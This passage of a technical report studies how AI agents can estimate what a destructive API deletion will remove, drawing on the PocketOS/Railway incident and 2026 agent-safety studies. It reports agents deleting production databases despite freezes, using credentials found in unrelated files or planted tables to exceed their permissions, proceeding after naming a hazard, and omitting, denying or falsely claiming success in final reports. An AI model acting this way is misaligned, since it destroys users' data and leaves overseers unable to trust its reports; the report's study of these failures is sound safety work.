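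Agents don't reliably report even what they did, which is easier to report than why they did it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations and ran current models on them. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of its 49 harmful sessions. The PocketOS agent admitted the damage, but the researchers disregard agents' accounts when looking for causes.

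A log of the agent's tool calls could settle some of the claims, such as whether it opened any of Railway's pages. Crane published the delete command but not the calls that came before it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how to reconstruct losses caused by AI systems, would rate the evidence more highly if the company had kept linked records of the prompts, tool calls, credentials and backups.

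Reading the documentation might not have corrected a wrong guess about staging. Railway's API page distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment, but it doesn't explain whether deleting a volume removes its instances in every environment. An agent that noticed the distinction would have had a reason to look further.

### Six ways documentation can mislead

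The problems below usually arise because the agent has only part of the relevant text or applies a true sentence to a case it doesn't cover, and few involve a false sentence in the documentation.

**The warning is on another page.** Railway's warning about losing backups was on its backup page, not on the page for the delete call. An agent that had only that page would probably expect the backups to survive, because backups are meant to survive the loss of the original. GitHub's API reference for deleting a repository similarly leaves out its warnings about forks, which are on other pages.

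**The documentation may describe a different interface from the one the agent uses.** Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. An agent that read about the window and then called the API would have treated an irreversible action as reversible, and might have checked less carefully as a result.

**A general page conflicts with a product page.** Railway's pages disagree about what happens to newer backups when a customer restores an older one. The general backup page says they stay on the previous volume, which remains in the project but is no longer connected to the service. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's guide for one type of database, warns that restoring a backup removes any newer ones. Google's pages conflict in a similar way about whether shutting down a project stops all billing.

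An agent should assume the worse outcome and make a separate copy before restoring anything. Even if the general page is right, the newer backups are now on a volume that looks unused, and an agent that later deleted that volume as unused would delete the backups too.

**Documentation and products change at different times.** In August 2026, Railway's API page still described API deletions as permanent, about four months after Railway had made them reversible. Documentation can also change when the product hasn't. GitHub shortened its warning about deleted repositories without making clear whether anything else had changed.

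Outdated text can confuse even someone who checks the result. That same month, a customer (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*) deleted a volume through both the API and Railway's command-line tool. Both reported success, but the volume still appeared in the project. The customer concluded that the deletion had failed, tried several other methods and reported a bug. The volume was still in the 48-hour delay before deletion, but the API had returned only "true". An agent that checked its work by listing the volumes could make the same mistake, and might try something more drastic.

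**What a deletion removes, and whether it can be undone, depends on the customer's settings.** Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. It works only if the customer has turned it on, and only from the first full backup after that. An agent can't tell from the guide whether a particular customer has four weeks of history, two days or none. Salesforce's documentation has the same limitation, because each company decides, for some links between records, whether deleting one record also deletes the records linked to it.

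**The page may not cover deletion.** Railway's *Using Volumes*, the main guide to volumes, covers creating, connecting, browsing and resizing them, but in December 2026 it contained nothing about deleting them. An agent reading it can't tell whether deletion has no side effects, or has some that Railway describes elsewhere or that nobody has documented.

These problems can make a prediction wrong in either direction. The missing warning about backups and the dashboard's grace period made a deletion look safer than it was. The outdated word "permanently" makes a deletion look worse than it is, which is usually the less harmful mistake. But a user can still lose recoverable data if an agent says it is gone and nobody uses the restoration link before the 48 hours run out.

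### Types of resource, not numbers

Even complete and accurate documentation describes only types of resource. An agent can't learn from it how many resources a particular container holds, or how much anyone depends on them.

"Deletes all backups" is equally true of a volume with no backups and a volume with many. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. A customer who turns on all three schedules would therefore usually have about 13 scheduled backups (6 daily, 4 weekly and 3 monthly), plus any made by hand, while one who turns on none might have no backups.

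Documentation helps even less in judging how important the data is. The volumeDelete call is the same for an empty test volume and for one holding three months of reservations that the customer can't get from anywhere else. The second deletion is a disaster because of how PocketOS's customers run their businesses, which no vendor could have documented.

An agent can learn from a database's manual how to delete a table, but not that a particular table is a shop's only spare copy of its orders. Kaya and colleagues included this problem in one of their experiments, which gave AI agents databases for an invented shop and a series of administrative tasks. In one task, the agent had to tidy the production data by removing everything except five named sets of records, which did not include a full backup copy of the orders. With the databases in their standard configuration, agents permanently lost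 protected records in 392 trials across all the tasks. In 215 of those trials, they lost only the backup copy, either in this task or in one about freeing disk space.

The customer's own systems can supply some of what the documentation lacks. Before deleting anything, an agent could have used Railway's API to list the project's volumes, check a volume's details in one environment and list its backups. The results might not have shown how much the business depended on the data, but they could have shown that the volume belonged to production.

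### Would better documentation have helped?

One view of the PocketOS case is that documentation hardly mattered. The agent used a token that gave it far more access than its task required, and it apparently did not check what the volume was. A clearer warning on a page it never opened would not have prevented the deletion. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* similarly traces the loss to a broadly scoped credential and a system that allowed one call to delete the data and the backups.

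Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two earlier cases that also support this view. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club and its automated snapshots. Instructions did not stop the agent in any of the three cases, and each time the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. For DataTalks.Club, that layer was a snapshot that AWS support held internally.

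But narrower permissions have limits too. When Kaya and colleagues gave agents only the permissions that database vendors recommend for ordinary applications, losses fell on six of eight database systems, but the improvement was clear on only two. On four systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, the loss of original records barely changed, because the agents could still delete individual records. The study used small models run locally, so the rates may not apply to a model like Claude Opus 4.6. But any agent that needs permission to delete things for its work can delete the wrong thing. A narrower token would not have helped antjanlaban, who meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one.

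Agents may also seek more access. In the same study, the researchers left an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Qwen3.5-9B came across the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, mostly to make changes that its own permissions did not allow. The PocketOS agent's use of a token from an unrelated file looks similar.

Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that information can help. For each of five models, they reran the simulated incidents in which that model most often caused harm, changing one thing at a time. In their version of the Replit case, the most detailed note included a warning that running the tests would delete the production database.

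| Change to the simulation | Sessions with harm (lowest and highest of the five models) |
|---|---|
| None | 85% and 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool's output | 83% and 98% |
| Existing rule repeated in the user's message | 67% and 80% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% and 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% and 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure, causing harm in 1 of 40 sessions when it had the most detailed note. The benefit was not universal. In a separate analysis of 49 harmful sessions per model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the hazard and went ahead anyway in 22, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15. The researchers also knew what the hazard was when they wrote the notes, but a vendor often won't know.

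These results suggest that where an agent reads a warning matters as much as what the warning contains. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, but it did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164. Railway's sentence about wiping volumes states both an action and its consequence, but it was in a list of caveats on a separate page, where it was unlikely to affect an agent about to send a delete request. It might have had more effect in the delete tool's description, although the experiment tested notes after tool outputs, not tool descriptions.

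A prominent warning about backups in the documentation could also have helped the people at PocketOS, who might then have kept a recent copy somewhere else before the agent started its task. Crane complains that the warning was buried, and his newest usable backup was three months old.

Railway's Postgres guide now gives that advice. It warns that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume, and includes a script for making a daily copy that "survives anything happening to the project". But it tells customers to create the storage for this copy inside the same project, and doesn't explain how the copy would survive the project's deletion. A customer who wants to be sure should keep the copy outside Railway.

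## How can an agent estimate the loss before it makes the call?

An agent can estimate a range for the loss by combining the vendor's documentation, which covers types of resource, with its own counts of what the specific container holds. The range will have gaps where the vendor doesn't mention a type or the agent's permissions hide some of the contents. But the estimate often takes only a few read-only calls, and it lets the agent ask its user about specific mail, files and programs rather than whether it may delete an account.

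### The procedure

1. Identify the container by its ID, and check its name, its parent, whether it is active and whether anyone has locked it against deletion.
2. List the types of resource it can hold, and find what the vendor states about each type for the exact call and interface the agent will use.
3. Mark each type as destroyed, surviving, changed or not stated. A changed resource survives but loses something, such as its owner or a link to another record.
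4. Count the resources of each type with read-only calls.
5. Write down what the agent's credentials don't let it list.
6. Proceed, export the data first, choose a narrower action, or ask a person.

For a Google Cloud project, the command `gcloud projects describe` covers most of step 1. If the project is already in the `DELETE_REQUESTED` state, it is useful to ask whether someone should restore it before its contents disappear.

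For step 2, the vendor's full list of products or API methods is a better source of types than its page on deletion. An agent that starts from the deletion page will never mark anything "not stated", because it will only look for the types that the page mentions. An agent can complete much of this step directly from Salesforce's cascade flags, but most of the other delete calls in this report have no equivalent.

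*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool declares whether it reads, changes or destroys something, and which resources it touches. An agent there could look up what a call would destroy before making it. Real tools rarely have useful labels even for whether they read, change or destroy something. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined the labels on 98,291 tools from public MCP servers. Only 12.9% had a label that classified a change as destructive or not, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation.

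Trofimov and Novikov also argue that anyone relying on a tool should separate its established, assumed and unknown properties. An agent can do this in its notes for step 3, where it would list a recovery window taken from another vendor's documentation as an assumption.

Counting is risky too, because a call that looks read-only may not be. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can also run functions that do more than read. In the paper's review of tools, an AI-suggested rating treated a browser search tool as harmless and overlooked an option for naming an output file. An agent should also check whether a list continues on further pages, and count again just before the deletion if much time has passed since the first count.

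### Lower and upper bounds

The lower bound on the loss is the number of resources whose types the vendor says the deletion destroys. The upper bound also counts resources whose types the vendor doesn't mention.

Suppose a wholesale bakery asks an agent to delete the account of Farid, a buyer who has left. The platform is invented. The agent reads the vendor's pages, counts what the account holds and gets these results:

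| Type | Number | Documented outcome | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email messages | 9,000 | Destroyed | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Farid's own files | 1,200 | Destroyed | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Shared files | 300 | Surviving | 0 | 0 |
| Automations | 14 | Not stated | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 10,514 | | 10,200 | 10,214 |

The agent can tell the bakery that the deletion will destroy between 10,200 and 10,214 resources, plus anything it couldn't list. It needs to mention the unlisted resources because there could be many of them. If its credentials don't cover the bakery's accounting tool, neither bound would include any reports Farid owns there, and he might own hundreds.

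Both bounds also assume that the vendor's page is accurate. If the page is out of date and the deletion also removes the shared files, the loss is 10,514, above the upper bound. Neither bound counts resources that are changed but not deleted, so the agent should report those separately. For example, a shared file that survives without an owner isn't lost, but someone may have to repair its settings.

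The two bounds differ by only 14, or about 0.1% of the total, but that difference could be the most important part of the estimate, and an agent that looked only at the totals might dismiss it. Mail and files are mostly records of past work, which the agent can copy before the deletion, while an automation does work every day. One of Farid's might send the night's flour order to the mill, and another might warn drivers when a delivery address changes. If these stop, the first people affected may never have used Farid's account, and they may not connect a missing delivery with a former colleague's deleted login.

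Exporting an automation saves its instructions but doesn't keep it running. An automation could also survive the deletion and then fail because it signs in as Farid, in which case it should be marked "changed". With only 14 automations, the agent can open each one and note when it last ran, what it does and who receives the result, which would be impractical for 9,000 messages.

### What the vendor's silence is worth

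An agent can get an upper bound on the loss by assuming that every resource the vendor doesn't mention will be deleted, and a lower bound by assuming that all of them are safe. It can choose a figure in between if it has some idea of how often vendors fail to mention things their deletions destroy.

If deletion destroys half of 100 resource types like Farid's automations, 50 types are lost. If vendors mention 60% of these cascades and never claim one that doesn't happen, they mention 30 of the 50 and leave out the other 20. They also mention no cascade for the 50 types that survive, so 70 types go unmentioned, and 20 of those are destroyed. The chance that an unmentioned type is destroyed is therefore 20/70, or about 29%. For the 14 automations, the expected loss is about 4.

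These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the platforms in this report. The next table keeps the assumption that deletion destroys half the types and changes only how often vendors mention it:

| True cascades that vendors mention | Chance that an unmentioned type is destroyed | Expected loss out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 7 |
| 30% | 41% | 5.8 |
| 60% | 29% | 4 |
| 90% | 9% | 1.3 |

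The first row is a reasonable model of a very short API reference. Google's three-word description of users.delete mentions no cascades, so an agent can't infer from it whether calendars survive. An omission from a long help page that covers a dozen other types is better evidence.

All 14 automations are of one type, and the vendor probably treats them alike, so the deletion will likely remove all of them or none. "There is about a 29% chance of losing all 14" is therefore a more useful warning than the expected loss, "about four will go", which might lead the bakery to prepare to lose only a few, an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

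The calculation also ignores statements that a type survives, although the vendor in the example makes one about shared files. If vendors mentioned 60% of survivors as well as 60% of cascades, 20 of each would remain unmentioned, and the chance would return to 50%. The lack of a statement therefore lowers the estimated chance of loss only when vendors are more likely to mention a loss than a survival.

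Descriptions of agent tools sometimes omit side effects. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 17,030 tool descriptions with the tools' code. They found 1,907 inaccurate descriptions, and in 24.8% of these the main problem was an undeclared side effect. That is about 470 tools, or 3% of those compared. Many of the tools presumably had no side effects to declare, so the share is likely higher among tools that do. The study didn't cover vendors' help pages, so it doesn't measure how often they omit cascades.

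Interviews with software developers suggest that API specifications commonly leave out details of how the API behaves. In *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), 9 of 17 participants supplemented their formal specifications with separate written explanations of that behavior. The specifications gave the structure of requests and replies, but their meaning was often explained in prose or not at all.

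Waghmare and Sufi take a stricter approach to missing information. They sort tool calls into five classes by how reversible they are, and their system puts any unrecognised call in the worst class. This amounts to using the upper bound every time, which is a sensible default when the precaution takes little effort, such as spending ten minutes exporting files. When the precaution has serious drawbacks, such as delaying a security fix for a week, the agent also needs the probability.

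### The earliest loss

The bakery also needs to know how long it would have to undo the deletion, which a count doesn't show. The first permanent loss comes when the shortest recovery window among the container's contents ends, counting from the deletion. A user who wants everything back should treat that as the deadline for the whole container.

If a Google Cloud project has files in Cloud Storage, the agent can count on at most seven days before the first loss, rather than the project's 30. Google says the files "may be deleted after 7 days" but does not promise to keep them until then. If the project also uses Pub/Sub, for which Google gives no figure, the agent has no reliable deadline to report.

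*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weakest-part logic to sequences of actions. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be undone and how reliable that method is. Before a call, POLAR checks this record against the current state and scores the whole recovery plan by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. The tested version blocked any call that scored below 0.80.

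Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The stronger models often did worse with POLAR than without it. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they can't show whether the blocked calls should have been blocked.

A recovery window also matters only if somebody can use it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

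- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to put that state back.
- No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

An agent with ordinary administrator rights on Google Workspace does not meet the second condition, because only a super administrator can restore a deleted user. The agent cannot use the 20-day restoration window itself, but the organisation still can if the agent tells a super administrator about the deletion in time.

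The recovery window also includes the time it takes to notice the mistake. If the bakery reviews its automated orders once a month, a seven-day window will usually close before anyone looks. An agent can improve the chance of catching the mistake in time by asking the people affected, a day or two after the deletion, whether anything has stopped working.

### Importance and probability

To compare a few automations with thousands of messages, an agent needs some measure of importance. A simple approach is to multiply the importance of each resource by the probability of losing it, and add up the results:

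expected loss = sum of (importance × probability of loss)

Suppose the bakery rates Farid's mail at 20 points, his files at 30 and the 14 automations together at 80. The vendor says deletion removes the mail and files, so the probability of losing them is 1. The illustrative probability of losing the automations is 29%. The expected loss is therefore 20 + 30 + 23, or about 73 points. If the agent first exports the mail and files successfully, about 23 points remain, all from the automations. The points are invented, but the calculation shows where further checking would be most useful.

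Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use a sum of this kind in GuardedAct, a system that repairs applications made of many small connected services. A language model proposes repairs, such as restarting a service or redirecting its traffic. GuardedAct tries each repair on a simplified copy of the application, and then calculates its "blast radius":

B(a) = sum over services s of w(s) × p(s | a)

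Here a is the proposed action, w(s) is the importance of service s, based on how many requests it handles, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that the action will degrade the service. GuardedAct estimates this probability as the share of simulated time during which the service is much slower than before or returns many more errors. GuardedAct counts only services within three links of the one being repaired.

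In 500 trials on a test application, directly executing the language model's repairs degraded 25.6% of previously unaffected services. With GuardedAct, the figure was 5.2%, but 35% of actions went to a person for review. The trials covered five kinds of fault in one application, and GuardedAct assumes that its map of the connections between services is complete.

GuardedAct's five permitted actions don't include deletion, and parts of the method would have to change to cover it. Weighting by traffic would give almost no importance to a backup, because nobody reads one until something goes wrong. PocketOS's backups, for example, would have scored close to zero before the deletion.

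The rule for deciding whether to act would also need changing. GuardedAct calculates a rollback confidence from the blast radius and a reversibility score r between 0 and 1:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions, and GuardedAct goes ahead without review if RC is at least 0.6. An irreversible deletion would have r = 0. If its blast radius were 30% of B_max, RC would be 0.7 and the deletion would go ahead because the list included an even worse option. For a deletion, an agent should compare the loss with a fixed limit that its user has chosen.

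*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the probability of a mistake by its consequence, but uses the result to choose among six responses: execute, verify, try the action in a sandbox, ask for clarification, seek approval or abstain. In a simulation that gave several decision rules the same computing budget, 7.02% of tasks included a seriously harmful mistake under CASEL, compared with 14.75% under a rule that gave the most scrutiny to the most uncertain actions. Simply ranking actions by probability times consequence reduced the figure to 5.82%, but required a person's approval for 12.6% of actions, compared with 8.7% under CASEL.

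Zhang and colleagues' results support considering consequences as well as uncertainty. They don't show how much harm CASEL would prevent in a real company, because the researchers assumed how well each response would work, for example that human approval would remove 96% of errors. The researchers also allow the sandbox only for reversible changes and for tools that offer a trial run. These rules exclude irreversible deletions, for which a simulation would be most valuable.

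### When nobody can copy the vendor's servers

GuardedAct can simulate a repair because the application's operator knows how its services connect. A customer of Google or Microsoft doesn't have the code that carries out a cascading deletion, so the probabilities have to come from a source other than simulation.

Customers who run their own database can often inspect a change before it becomes permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) compared the changes an agent was about to make in a MySQL database with the ones a person had approved, and rejected any mismatch before the database saved it. With GitHub, the data could be read back only after the request had made the changes.

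Developers often test software on an emulator, a program that imitates a cloud vendor's API, instead of on the real cloud. Emulators are a poor guide for an agent planning a deletion, because they may lack the deletion call or imitate it incorrectly. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the popular emulator Moto covered about 32% of the calls in four AWS services. In one of these, a network firewall service, Moto could imitate creating a firewall but not deleting one. Moto also reported success when deleting a virtual private cloud, a customer's own isolated network within AWS, that still had an internet gateway attached, though AWS rejects that request. Mazhar (2024) also found differences between emulators and the real services in a study of 255 calls on Azure and AWS.

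Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model write the emulator from the vendor's documentation. This could cover far more calls, but they acknowledge that the emulator's accuracy would depend on the documentation. If the vendor doesn't mention automations, the person or model writing the emulator has to guess what happens to them. An agent that tried the deletion on the emulator would then get a definite answer based on that guess.

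A mock, which supplies artificial replies for a test, also can't show what a successful deletion removes. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) generates varied replies, including errors and timeouts, using only the API specification and the values in the request. This is an easy way to test whether an agent copes with a failed deletion.

Language models can also simulate the platform and predict its response. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures this ability by giving a model the current state and the logic that implements the action. Cloud vendors don't publish that logic for their cascading deletions, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well models predict without it.

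Real observations can correct some of these guesses. *ClawsBench* (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Google Drive and three other services for testing agents, and checked them against responses recorded from real accounts. It documented 65 quirks of the real APIs and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the imitations. Bhatnagar and colleagues plan to run the same calls on their emulator and the real cloud and investigate any differences.

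Vendors could remove much of the guesswork. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services offer each agent a lightweight private copy of their state, where the agent could try an action before merging the result. Until services offer this, a disposable account on the real platform is probably the closest substitute.

### A trial in a test account

The bakery could create a test user with one message, one private file, one file shared with a second test user and one automation that runs every hour. The trial would follow the pattern in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (2026), where a program reads a resource, deletes it and tries to read it again. The first read proves that the resource existed. If all three requests succeed, the program reports a faulty deletion.

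An agent should interpret the last read more cautiously, because a resource that is still visible might have survived or might be in a recovery window before deletion. The Railway volume was in such a window when a customer mistook its delayed deletion for a bug. The agent should also check whether the automation runs in the next hour and whether the second user can still open the shared file.

A trial deletion can reveal effects the vendor hasn't documented, such as whether the automation disappears at once or remains but can no longer sign in, and whether a restore brings it back in working order. To count as evidence, the trial has to use the same API call, product edition and relevant settings as the real deletion. A test in the web console could give a different result, because the console may transfer files or delay the deletion when the API doesn't.

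Even a well-matched trial leaves much unknown. If the agent checks only on the first day, it won't see what the vendor destroys on day 7 or day 20. A new test user won't have Farid's legal holds, his old group memberships or any type of resource that nobody thought to create. The agent also can't use the trial to count his automations or find out that the mill depends on one of them. And the vendor may change the rules the following month.

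If the test automation survives, the chance that the real automations will be deleted falls from 29% to about 7%, assuming that a trial like this would reveal a true deletion 80% of the time and never give a false alarm. The 80% is another illustrative figure, and it should be lower if the test account differs much from the real one. If the test automation disappears, the agent can count all 14 real automations in the lower bound, which becomes 10,214.

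The test account should belong to a separate organisation on the platform, with credentials that don't work on the real organisation. Otherwise an agent that confuses two IDs could delete Farid's real account during the trial.

### Choosing what to do

An agent can reasonably proceed with a deletion without asking again in two cases, though few real accounts will fit either. In the first, the user requested the deletion, the container is empty and the agent's credentials let it see everything inside. In the second, the expected loss is below a limit the user has set and nothing important is unlisted.

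Exporting first is the natural choice for Farid's messages and files. Waghmare and Sufi would require the agent to confirm that the copy exists before making the call, and to treat the deletion as unprotected if the copy fails. But a copy doesn't protect everything around the data. In their experiments, restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased work that someone else had added since the copy was made. An exported file may also lose its sharing settings, and an export can't ensure that an order still goes out to the mill.

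A narrower action is better for the automations. If the bakery only wants to stop Farid from signing in, the agent could check what the vendor says about blocked users' automations, then block his access and keep the account. It could then transfer the 14 automations one at a time and watch each one run under its new owner before deleting anything.

If the agent can't transfer them, it should ask. Kovalenko and Redchych's rule for any destructive call is to propose it and wait for confirmation, but people can't make a good decision if the proposal leaves out the consequences. "Delete Farid's account?" is easy to approve without thinking. The bakery would make a better decision if the agent explained that it had saved the mail and files, that 14 automations might stop, that one of them had ordered flour the night before, and that it couldn't see into the accounting tool.

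## How well do language models predict side effects, and does documentation help?

Language models predict side effects poorly when they can't see the rules that cause them, and much better when they can read those rules. Vendor documentation helps most when it covers something a model didn't learn in training. No published study appears to test whether models can predict the documented cascade from a deletion, so the evidence comes from studies of updates, searches and ordinary office tasks. These studies all date from 2026, and newer models have already replaced most of the models tested.

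### Hidden rules in ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. As on Salesforce, each company can add its own rules that make one change trigger others. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, none of which the models could see. In 50 of its 234 tasks, an agent had to complete a job of about 13 steps without breaking a stated constraint, such as a ban on giving people equipment above their security clearance.

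In one example, an agent assigns two more pieces of equipment to a user. One workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three items, and another then removes any equipment the user is no longer cleared for. The platform reports that each request succeeded, so the agent has no sign that anything went wrong.

Gupta and colleagues ran the agents with the platform's ordinary replies, and again with a log of the database changes each action caused. The table shows how often agents completed the task without breaking a constraint.

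| Model | Ordinary replies | Replies and logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

GPT-5.1 went from one success in 50 tasks to seven, and Sonnet 4.5 went from two to 15. With ordinary replies, the agents completed between 22% and 38% of the tasks if broken constraints are ignored, so they broke a constraint in most of the tasks they appeared to finish.

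The logs help because an agent can see what its last action did and adjust the next one, but they arrive too late to prevent a deletion. An agent that reads that three databases are gone might restore the project quickly, if the platform allows it. Many companies also don't give agents such logs, which can be slow, expensive and restricted to senior administrators. In this experiment, the logs raised Sonnet 4.5's cost per task from $1.79 to $3.60.

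Agents can often undo side effects if they see them before a change is final. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that shows an agent the effects of each command but holds the changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. This works for files on a user's own computer, but a customer can't install such a system on Google's or Microsoft's servers.

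Gupta and colleagues also asked models to predict the log before seeing it. They scored predictions by dividing the number of changes that appear in both the predicted and actual lists by the number that appear in either. An agent that expected the Harbour Hotels deletion to remove 41 records, when it would remove 241, would score 17%.

The models did about as well as that. Over sequences of one to five actions, GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. They predicted the whole list of changes correctly in only 5% to 9% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 tended to predict far too few changes, which is the dangerous kind of mistake for a deletion. The task is hard partly because there are so many effects to predict. In one example, a single update led to 88 logged changes in four tables.

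### When the model can read the rules

*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the prediction test with some newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an overlap of about 40% for a single action, but only 10.5% for the fifth action in a sequence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% for a single action in the first study and 37% in the second, so small differences between the two studies' results don't mean much.

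Their own benchmark, CascadeBench, is a better test of whether written rules help. The researchers invented database tables that no model could have seen in training, and ran each action on a live ServiceNow system to record what happened. Each action triggered between three and seven rules. Four leading models then predicted the changes with different amounts of help:

| What the model had | Overlap with the actual changes |
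|---|---|
| No rules | 10–11% |
| Rules it found by searching the live system | 30–32% |
| All the relevant rules in its prompt | 38–42% |

The difference was larger for effects that spread from one table to another, which most resemble a deletion cascade. Without the rules, three of the four models scored zero on these effects and Opus 4.6 scored 4%. With the rules in the prompt, the four scored between 64% and 69%, and they did almost as well when they had to find the rules themselves. These figures come from 37 test sequences and use a more lenient score, which requires the right table and field but not the right new value. This score suits deletions reasonably well, since a deleted record has no new value to predict.

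This is the strongest evidence that an agent should read the rules before it acts. But the models read the rules that the platform runs, not a vendor's description of them. Salesforce's cascade flags are similar, because they come from the company's own system. For Google's and Microsoft's cascades, an agent has only the vendors' written descriptions. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues also acknowledge that if an agent lacks permission to see the rules, searching for them gives it no advantage.

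Models tended to make two kinds of mistake even when given every relevant rule. In two cases that the researchers examined closely, models found 75–85% of the changes from the first two rules but only 4–11% of those from rules late in the chain. Models also often predicted a change to only one record when a rule changed many. At the lift firm, a model could find the lifts but miss their inspections, or count one inspection per lift instead of five. An agent is therefore better off using the rules to decide where to look, and then counting the records with a search.

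An agent could also learn the rules by experiment. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues tested this in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (September 2026), using a simpler ServiceNow system with 25 hidden rules. One agent looked up the relevant rules for each question, and its predictions overlapped with the actual changes by 69% to 83%, depending on the model. Another agent had already changed some records and written down the rules it inferred from the results, and its overlap was 76% to 90%. Both agents could read the rule definitions, so the experiments seem to have helped beyond reading alone. This supports trying a deletion in a test account first, although these experiments changed fields and didn't delete anything.

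The written notes could also go out of date. All three models updated their notes when the researchers changed one rule and later added another. But when the researchers switched a rule off, no model deleted it from its notes, even though it had disappeared from the list of active rules. An agent that keeps notes on a vendor's deletion rules could likewise keep relying on a 30-day recovery window that the vendor has withdrawn.

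### Which records would this request delete?

*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) tested more recent models on a narrower question. In MongoDB, a database, a filter selects the records that meet certain conditions, and a delete request can remove every record that its filter matches. The researchers gave models 300 small collections of about eight records each and asked which records a filter would match. An answer counted only if the whole list was right.

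Each case combined three or four documented MongoDB matching rules that people often get wrong. For example, a filter for values "greater than null" matches nothing, although it looks as if it should find every record where the field isn't empty.

| Model | From memory | With a sheet of ten rules | After running the filter as a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 100% |
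| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |

The rule sheet is a best case for documentation because it was short, checked against the real database and placed directly in the prompt. It raised the two weakest models to the level of the strongest, but it didn't help GPT-5.5, which could presumably apply most of the rules without it.

Running the filter as a search, which deletes nothing, worked even better for three of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception because it sometimes changed the filter first, so the database returned correct results for a different filter. An agent that uses a search to preview a deletion should therefore copy the filter exactly.

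About four-fifths of the wrong answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro listed too many records, which would only cause a false alarm. But 63% of Opus 4.8's wrong answers listed too few, which would understate the damage. Three of the models had also written the test cases, and they got between 10% and 31% of their own cases wrong, so an agent that can write a valid delete request may still fail to predict what the request will remove.

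These scores are much higher than the ServiceNow scores, but the task is much easier. All the records were in the prompt, and the models only had to find the ones that the filter selected directly. Neither the question nor the search covered anything else that a platform might delete along with those records.

### What API documentation adds

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, February 2026) measured the effect of ordinary API documentation. It tested nine models on 224 tasks, using copies of the file service Box, the messaging service Slack, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar. In one condition, the agent had only the service's name and web address, so it had to rely on memory or trial and error. In another, it also received the service's API specification. To pass, the agent had to make every requested change and no others.

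Giving agents the relevant documentation raised their pass rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. A weighted score that gave partial credit rose by only 2.4 points, and the researchers estimated a 73% probability that this improvement was real. They suggest that documentation helps agents finish simple tasks but helps less with complicated ones.

The result is clearer for Box, which released an API for Hubs, a feature that collects files in a shared space, in July 2025, after the training data for most of the models ended. Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on Hub tasks, compared with 3.4 on other Box tasks. In one Hub task without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called Collections, got nothing useful back and reported success anyway. With documentation, it found the right calls and completed the task.

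If the same pattern holds for deletions, a help page should be most useful for new or obscure rules, such as Google's 2026 change to what happens to a deleted user's secondary calendars. A short API reference like the one for users.delete may add much less, since models probably already know how to make the call.

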